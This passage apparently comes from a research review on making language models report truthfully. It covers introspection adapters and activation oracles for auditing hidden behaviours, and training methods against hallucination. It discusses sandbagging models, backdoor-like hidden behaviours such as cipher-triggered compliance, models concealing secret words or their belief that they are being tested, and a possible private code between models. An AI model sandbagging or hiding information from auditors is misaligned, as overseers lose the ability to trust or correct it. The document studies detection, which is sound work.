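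The best tool that reads a model's internals reached 44% on AuditBench. These are real gains on models unlike those in training, and most of the improvement can't come from memorized descriptions. But the first two tests don't penalize wrong guesses as long as one guess is right, so an adapter can do well by suggesting many plausible behaviours.

For the encrypted requests, the adapter reported that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but it didn't mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models never learned to produce them. The adapter probably couldn't detect this detail.

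The adapter made less careful claims about models that hide their abilities, a behaviour called sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute had built these models for an exercise in which ten detection methods failed. The adapter typically produced statements like "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". The passwords and subject categories in these statements came from the sandbagging models in its training set and did not match the behaviour of the models under test. The adapter may have detected sandbagging in general and added details from its training, much as the street-sign policy learned to name a street without being able to read the sign.

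Even the general claim of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model sandbags. The two sandbagging models made it in 33.0% of responses, about twice the 15.8% rate of other misaligned models. If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single such response raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to about 2%. An auditor could ask many questions and compare rates, but that works only if the rate of false claims is similar across models. Shenoy and colleagues caution that their baseline covers a limited set of models, none of them benign. The sandbagging models might also share some incidental feature, such as response style, with the sandbagging variants in the training set.

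### Does DPO reduce false reports?

The adapters have a high rate of false positives. When Shenoy and colleagues attached them to models without the behaviours seen in training, the adapters tended to report those behaviours anyway. The problem was worst on the unmodified base model, where many of the reports were false in this way.

They added the DPO stage to reduce such reports, and they suggest that it works by suppressing invented behaviours. But their comparison of adapters with and without DPO measured the share of responses that correctly describe the implanted behaviour. DPO raised this share, most on AuditBench and on variants with one harmful behaviour hidden among harmless ones. If every response names some behaviour, more correct reports mean fewer wrong ones on those models. But a model with nothing implanted has no behaviour to describe correctly, so this comparison can't show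 whether DPO makes the adapter invent fewer behaviours there.

Shenoy and colleagues mention another possible reason for the gain. Fine-tuning on only 40% of the behaviours worked just as well on AuditBench, so some of the fine-tuning may be unhelpful, and DPO may help partly by replacing it. The comparison doesn't separate pairs where the true description was chosen from pairs where the adapter's own report was chosen, so it isn't evidence for or against writing chosen responses with the answer key.

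### Activation oracles

Activation oracles, another kind of reporting tool, answer questions in plain language about a model's internal activations as it processes a text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made these oracles by fine-tuning copies of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and the researchers add the studied model's activations to the oracle's own internal state at the placeholders.

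Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three types: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations. The answers were written with access to the full text, while the oracle has only activations from it. This is the same imitation gap as for the blurred street sign. On tests such as extracting a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say, the oracles matched or beat earlier methods for reading a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also noted that the oracles often guess wrong. Because training never taught them to express uncertainty, they frequently answer when their confidence is low.

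Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and tended to invent details confidently when pressed for specifics. In one test, the oracle had to predict a model's answer to an arithmetic problem from the model's activations, before the model wrote anything. The oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was. It seems to have learned what kind of answer to give without learning to give the correct one, like the model that Kang and colleagues trained on B and C answers.

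The oracles may also get some answers right without reading the model's thoughts. Much of their training consists of predicting nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and use that text to answer. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. On three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles did no better, or barely better, than chance.

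One of those results may partly reflect how the researchers read the answers. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle gets only 50% of yes-or-no questions right because it answers "No" by default. But it had information that those answers did not convey. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that when cases are ranked by the probability the oracle gives to "Yes" relative to "No", a sycophantic case ranks above an ordinary one 83% of the time.

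### Questions that the activations may not answer

Bauer and colleagues attribute some of the vagueness and invention to the training questions. The older dataset asks about specific details of a complicated prompt. They argue that the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, and that when the information is missing, training on such questions may directly reward guessing.

To create replacement questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the written reasoning of the model under study. Sonnet split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, the activations may already indicate which approach the model is about to try. Replacing only the older question set raised the average score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is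 chance. This was the largest gain from any single change they made, and their full recipe reached 0.435.

The gain may not be due to answerability, because the new questions also differ in other ways. They concern the model's own reasoning rather than a prompt, and a newer model wrote them. Sonnet judged it plausible that the activations contain the answers, but nobody verified this. Invention also became more common at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. As they added their other changes, the score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Giving the oracle activations from more positions in the text also helped, probably because it then had more of the relevant information.

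When they tried adding DPO, training was unstable, and the oracle often collapsed into giving much the same output for different inputs. They also struggled to get a language model to distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. Grading is easier for introspection adapters because the judge only has to compare a report with one known description. For an open question about an activation, a grader may have the text but not a record of what the activation retains of it, so it could reward a lucky guess or penalize a correct reading.

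Natural language autoencoders do not use written answers in their main training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward was higher when the rebuilt activation matched the original more closely. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

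These descriptions can't take facts from an answer key, but the reward doesn't check their individual claims. A description could include a false detail if that detail doesn't make the activation harder to rebuild. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* raises the related concern that the two models might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

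### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

Auditors could tolerate frequent guesses if they knew which answers were guesses. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to identify guesses, using four oracles and the secret-word task. The task had 20 possible words, and each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle. The middle column shows how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the four oracles.

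| Source of the confidence figure | Ranks right above wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high", out of five labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the word among the 20 candidates | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

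The confidence numbers the oracles write don't show whether their answers are right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. But when asked repeatedly, these oracles gave the right word more consistently than wrong ones. Their probabilities reflect uncertainty that their written answers leave out, which is the same gap between internal calibration and tone that users face with ordinary chatbots.

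Torrielli and colleagues attribute the false confidence to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right, and cite evidence that instruction tuning makes this worse. If so, the oracle's own training need not have created the false confidence, though the plainly stated answers in that training did nothing to remove it.

Listing the candidates also made the oracles more accurate. When they wrote freely, they were right 22% to 43% of the time, and most of their errors were words not on the list, such as "secret" or "password". When the researchers compared only the 20 candidates, accuracy rose to 53% to 65%. The oracles had often detected the hidden word but ranked a generic one higher.

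Agreement between samples can also serve as a filter. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An auditor searching for an unknown objective usually has no list of candidates and no labelled examples for setting such a threshold. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues suggest using agreement or answer probabilities to decide which reports to check first.

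Every model in the secret-word experiments had a secret word, so the results don't show how much the samples would agree if there were none. Choosing among 20 candidates always produces one of them, so high agreement could reflect only a default guess, like the numbers the oracle gave for every arithmetic problem.

### A verbalizer that invents fewer names

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* describes a method that reconstructs a text from a single activation, then has a separate model answer questions using only that text. The paper tests the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of notes about fictitious patients and compares it with three verbalizers that answer questions directly from the activation. The paper's verbalizer rarely invents patients' names, which might seem to result from preference training.

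| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct verbalizers | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| Reconstruction, before DPO | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Reconstruction, after DPO | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

Invented names were already rare before DPO and became slightly more common after it, so the preference stage can't explain the difference. DPO improved recovery of the general meaning but worsened the answers about age and sex. After DPO, the answers about a patient's sex were no more accurate than answers given without any text.

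The method's design is a better explanation. A direct verbalizer must respond to "What is the patient's name?", and it was trained on about 330,000 questions that all had answers. On the main test, the three direct verbalizers answered at least 99.9% of questions. A model that reconstructs text can leave out a name, and the separate model then has none to report. The training texts also came from sources such as news and Wikipedia, where patients' names are presumably rare, so the omissions may result more from that rarity than from learned caution.

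### Training without a "nothing to report" case

If every training case has something to report, a model can learn to invent things even when everything in the labels is readable. This alone could explain the false positives of introspection adapters. Even the harmless variants in their training set have a behaviour, such as speaking as a safety-minded medical expert, so "nothing to report" is never the correct label. By the averaging argument from the street-sign example, an adapter that detects no clear sign of a behaviour therefore learns to report one anyway.

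The same argument implies that the mix of training cases affects what the adapter reports when it is unsure. Shenoy and colleagues saw this effect when they added the harmless variants to training without DPO. On one group of AuditBench models, the average rate of correct reports of misaligned behaviour fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour.

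In this setting, the answer key could help to solve the problem, because developers know which behaviours they did not implant. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model has a described behaviour, and it learned to answer more than 90% of them correctly. These questions give the adapter practice at answering no, but every model variant still had some implanted behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues didn't report whether the adapter then invented fewer behaviours for an unmodified model.

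Labelling an unmodified model "nothing to report" is also risky, because the answer key lists only the behaviours the developers know about. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour that was missing from the labels. The adapters reported it in only 8% to 10% of responses, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers introduced the behaviour after training the adapter. An incomplete key may therefore teach an adapter to report real behaviours less often.

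Training can similarly make activation oracles worse at reporting particular information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles to read activations from models that were hiding a secret word. For models trained to give hints, an oracle trained on the ordinary base model named the word 94% of the time. This fell to 71% for an oracle trained on a model hiding a different word, and to 35% for one trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, so the oracle had kept the information but lost the tendency to say the word. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in all the training activations but was never the answer. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

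Confident invention and silence thus both depend on how the labels relate to what the tool can read, and an auditor may have trouble noticing either. An auditor could check a report by examining how the model produced it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained 32 pairs of small adapters to make decisions as particular characters would. One adapter in each pair was set up to report faithfully on what drives its decisions, and the other was not. The researchers then measured which adapter weights mattered for making decisions and which for reporting on them. In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on the same layer, and the two patterns of important weights were more alike than in the unfaithful models. A similar measurement might help show whether a report about an unfamiliar model draws on the behaviour it describes, but the experiment used models whose faithfulness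 the researchers had arranged in advance.

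## Using the answer key to choose among the model's own answers

When an introspection adapter wrote no good report, Shenoy and colleagues had to take the chosen response from the answer key. A developer can leave out this fallback and use the key only to rank or label the policy's own responses, so no chosen response contains text from the key.

Choosing between the policy's own answers gives it far less information from the answer key than correcting them does. A corrected birthday specifies one of 365 dates, which is about 8.5 bits of information, while a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit.

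### How a lucky guess can beat a hedge

Choosing among the policy's own answers does not by itself keep training from removing its hedges. Suppose a developer samples eight answers for each photograph of the blurred street sign. The policy can't read the sign, but on about 55% of the photographs at least one answer names the right street by luck. If the developer ranks "illegible" no higher than a wrong name, "illegible" never wins a comparison and sometimes loses to a lucky guess, so training still removes it. If the developer ranks it between a right name and a wrong one, and pairs the best answer with the worst, "illegible" beats a wrong name on about 43% of the photographs and loses to a right one on fewer than 5%.

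Most tests score abstentions no higher than errors. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A developer who ranks hedged answers sensibly in training can still lose the benefit by using such a benchmark to choose the final model.

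### Long answers ranked by their share of correct facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving long answers to factual questions. Their answer key is the web, which they check with a program called VeriScore. It splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence, and counts the claims that the evidence supports. For each question, they sampled ten answers and paired the two with the largest difference in the share of supported claims. They also required the two answers to differ in length by no more than about 10%, because more factual answers tend to be shorter, and without this limit DPO teaches the model to write much shorter answers. They collected 3,700 pairs this way. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on its own best-scoring answers to other questions.

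They compared DPO with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the mathematics experiments. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
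| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO made the answers much more accurate without reducing the number of correct claims. On biographies, the share of claims that were supported rose from 25.9% to 46.6%. That share fell when Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer biographies written from retrieved passages. This difference is what one would expect if unfamiliar facts in the chosen texts do harm, although the two studies used different models and scoring.

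However, GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to those of the DPO model. GRPO avoided this mainly because its reward included a bonus for answers that a judge model preferred to the original's. Without the bonus, GRPO's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons, so the bonus accounts for about two thirds of its lead over DPO. A model rewarded only for correct facts can add true statements that nobody asked for. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

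Rewarding the share of supported claims also doesn't teach a model to state only what it knows. If an answer has $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, this part of the reward is $F/(T+1)$. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being right raises the expected reward whenever

$$p>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

A model with 45% of its claims supported therefore gains by adding a claim it is only 50% sure of. The threshold rises as the model improves, but the reward has no term for marking a claim as doubtful. Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus for the number of supported claims, which lowers the threshold. With the largest bonus, the model made 44.2 supported and 17.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 29.0 and 10.8 without the bonus.

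Chaduvula and colleagues use coarser labels, for whole responses that the policy didn't write. To the public preference pairs described earlier, they added responses in which a language model had inserted false claims into correct answers. Besides swapping misordered pairs, their method, F-DPO, changes the loss for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated response:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\lambda]\big)$$

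In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 100. The weight on a pair of factual and hallucinated responses then stays above one half until the odds of the factual response against the hallucinated one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, so the weight stays high for practically all of training.

F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% after standard DPO. Standard DPO made Qwen2-7B hallucinate more often, at a rate of 23.8%. With swapping alone the rate was 17.6%, with the new term alone it was 15.0%, and with both it was 8.2%. Gemma-2-2B got slightly worse under F-DPO, going from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. But Qwen2.5-14B also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers.

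### Image descriptions that the policy wrote

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, more directly compared choosing among a model's own answers with writing corrections. They trained a classifier to judge whether a response about an image contains any hallucination, and gave it the correct answer. LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote five responses to each prompt. They used the response the classifier rated least likely to contain a hallucination as the chosen response, and the one it rated most likely as the rejected response.

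Yu and colleagues also replaced the chosen responses with reference answers from the dataset. The model trained on its own responses named false objects in 13.7% of descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 24.3% for the model trained on reference answers. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, their hallucination rates were 34% and 48%. These results favour choosing among the model's own responses over using written answers. But the reference answers also differ from the model's responses in style, so details that the model couldn't see may not explain the whole gap. Both models had already been trained on reference answers in an earlier round, which Yu and colleagues included because it made the descriptions longer.

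They discarded prompts for which all five responses contained hallucinations, or none did. When they kept these prompts, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65%, up from 61% before any training. If all five responses are wrong, the best of them is still wrong, and training reinforces it. But discarding these prompts removes the questions the policy most needs to learn to decline. The method can teach it to decline only if one of the five responses declines and the classifier accepts that response.

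Their full method reduced faulty descriptions on AMBER from 34.7% to 13.6%, but also reduced coverage from 51.6% to 48.6%. In the same comparison, OPA-DPO, which trains on GPT-4V's corrections, had 11.4% faulty descriptions and 45.5% coverage. Choosing among the model's own answers therefore kept more correct content but left slightly more errors.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, studied objects that a model guesses from the scene, such as a sink in a bathroom. They masked these objects out of photographs and kept the images for which the model still mentioned the missing object in at least half of its descriptions. They had the model continue the same opening text in different ways. A chosen sentence names only objects that an object detector finds in the image, and a rejected sentence names at least one that it doesn't find. Because both sentences follow the same words, the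 loss compares only the sentences themselves.

They tested the trained model on about 800 masked images that had misled several models. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 13B mentioned the missing object in 67.9% of its descriptions, and answered "yes" 69.5% of the time when asked whether the object was visible. After training, these figures fell to 17.5% and 43.8%. The model had learned to leave the object out much more reliably than to recognize that it was missing. Even the second improvement is hard to interpret, because every object asked about is absent, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

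### Forecasts ranked by what happened

In forecasting, the answer key doesn't exist until the event is over. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, took about 12,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether Sam Altman would attend the presidential inauguration. Two 14-billion-parameter models read news summaries and reasoned through each question twice, ending each time with a probability. The response whose probability was closer to the outcome became the chosen one. If the event did not happen, for example, a forecast of 4% beat one of 8%. After DPO on 9,427 such pairs, the researchers tested the models on 2,300 questions about later events.

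They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random.

| Model | Before training | Random labels | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
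| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control models were trained on the same news and reasoning, so most of the improvement must come from the outcomes. The improvement brought both models level with GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 0.196.

A corrector who rewrote the forecasts after the event could cite reasons that nobody had at the time, and would have little reason to write "70%". Suppose that the policy can't distinguish between many events, and that 70% of them happen. Fine-tuning on forecasts rewritten as 100% or 0% would teach the policy to answer "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" the other three, with no relation to which events happen. Its expected Brier score would be 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would get by always answering 70%. In Turtel and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, the policy wrote both forecasts without knowing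 the outcome, and the outcome determines only which one is preferred.

Their ranking still favours overconfidence. On the same events, a forecast of 95% is nearer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, so it wins seven comparisons in ten. Yet its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.27. Turtel and colleagues point out that the Brier score penalizes large errors more heavily, but a preference pair records only which forecast was nearer, so training on the pairs loses this penalty. A developer could restore it by weighting each pair by the difference between the two squared errors. Training would then favour the higher forecast only if the true probability were above the midpoint of the two, which is 82.5% in this example.

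The test results are consistent with bolder forecasts. The share of Phi-4's forecasts that were nearly right (a squared error below 0.05) rose from 21.0% to 35.7%. The share that were badly wrong (above 0.5, which means giving the wrong outcome a probability of more than about 71%) also rose, from 7.3% to 8.9%. Both shares rose for DeepSeek-R1 14B too. The bolder forecasts were more accurate on average, but Turtel and colleagues do not report calibration error, so it is unclear whether the models were underconfident before training or became overconfident after it.

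### An honest refusal as the chosen response

A developer can also make abstention the chosen response. An admission of ignorance brings in no facts from the answer key, so it matters less who writes it. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tried this on a model that calls external tools. Reinforcement learning had taught the model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason before calling a tool, and had raised its score on tool tasks from 0.22 to 0.45. But the model had also become much more likely to invent a tool or otherwise hallucinate. The rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when a request needed a tool and none was available, and from 54.7% to 100% when the model had only an irrelevant tool.

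Yin and colleagues then applied DPO with two kinds of pairs. In the first, the necessary tool was missing, and the chosen response admitted this while the rejected one invented the tool and its output. The second kind was meant to keep the model from learning to refuse everything: the tool was available, and the chosen response used it while the rejected one refused. Hallucination rates fell to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with an irrelevant one. The score on tool tasks also fell, to 0.34, which cancelled about half of the earlier gain. An instruction in the prompt not to use unavailable tools made little difference.

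They describe the result as a fundamental tradeoff between reliability and capability, but one DPO experiment on one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The prompt lists the available tools, so the model has all the information it needs to refuse only when it should. A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know has a harder task, because it must judge its own knowledge.

### Scoring abstention above a wrong answer

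In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to make that judgement. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-way reward that scored abstentions as −1. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents.

| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
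|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| GRPO, abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Using the key to grade the model's answers produced more correct answers and fewer false ones than using it as training text. Unfamiliar facts in the training text may not be the only reason for the difference. Fine-tuning on the correct answers also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%, so the model had probably stopped working through questions before answering.

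But grading alone did not preserve abstention. GRPO compares each response with the average score of the other attempts at the same question. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, the two-way reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing. With the three-way reward, the abstentions score above average. When the attempts also include a correct answer, that answer scores highest, which discourages needless abstention.

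Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If abstaining scores $r$, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$. They tested the different scores on CRAG, the question set used in training, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Score for abstaining | Answer if more certain than | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
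| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced false answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to 75% reduced false answers by another 3.6 points and correct answers by another 6.1. About 13% of the answers the model gave up in the first step were correct, compared with about 63% in the second. These are only estimates because each row is a separate training run, but they suggest that the model gave up its least reliable answers first.

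### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, with the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, and is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true confidence. On the blurred street sign, "Birch Street, 25%" earns 0.06 on average and "Birch Street, 100%" loses 0.5.

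The squared penalty matters because, as Damani and colleagues prove, a logarithmic penalty can encourage wrong answers even though it also rewards accurate confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest guess at the street name would lose about 0.31 on average, while a name that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would lose nothing.

The model was trained on HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs needed to answer them removed. It was then tested on similar questions and on six other datasets.

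| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After the model was trained only for correctness, its calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers on both tests (37% and 46%), as it would if the model claimed complete confidence almost every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding accurate confidence fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy, though the model remained noticeably miscalibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

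For one variant trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty in its own solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This version was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the fine-tuning made it forget some of what it knew.

### False statements, lost correct answers and calibration

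The table compares the approaches before and after training. The measures differ too much to rank the rows.

| Approach | Study | False statements | Correct content | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own long answers | Chen and colleagues | 55.0% → 32.2% of claims | 23.5 → 25.7 claims per answer | Not reported |
| DPO on the model's own image descriptions, 7B | Yu and colleagues | 34.7% → 13.6% of descriptions | 51.6% → 48.6% coverage | Not reported |
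| DPO on forecasts, Phi-4 | Turtel and colleagues | 7.3% → 8.9% badly wrong | 21.0% → 35.7% nearly right | Not reported |
| DPO towards honest refusals | Yin and colleagues | 90.2% → 55.8% with no tool | 0.45 → 0.34 on tool tasks | Not reported |
| Reward for abstaining when unsure, Llama | Wei and colleagues | 53.1% → 20.5% of questions | 32.1% → 31.0% of questions | Not reported |
| Reward for accurate confidence | Damani and colleagues | 60.3% → 37.9% of questions | 39.7% → 62.1% of questions | 0.53 → 0.03 |

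Damani and colleagues' model makes fewer false statements only because it became more accurate. It still answers every question, and training for correctness alone reduced errors just as much. But it also states its confidence, so users can ignore answers below a threshold they choose, and set a higher threshold for a medical question than for a trivia question. Wei and colleagues' reward builds one threshold into the model during training. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in each question. This would combine the two approaches, since the same model could answer a question at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. Evaluators could then check whether its error rate falls as the threshold rises, without trusting its stated confidence.
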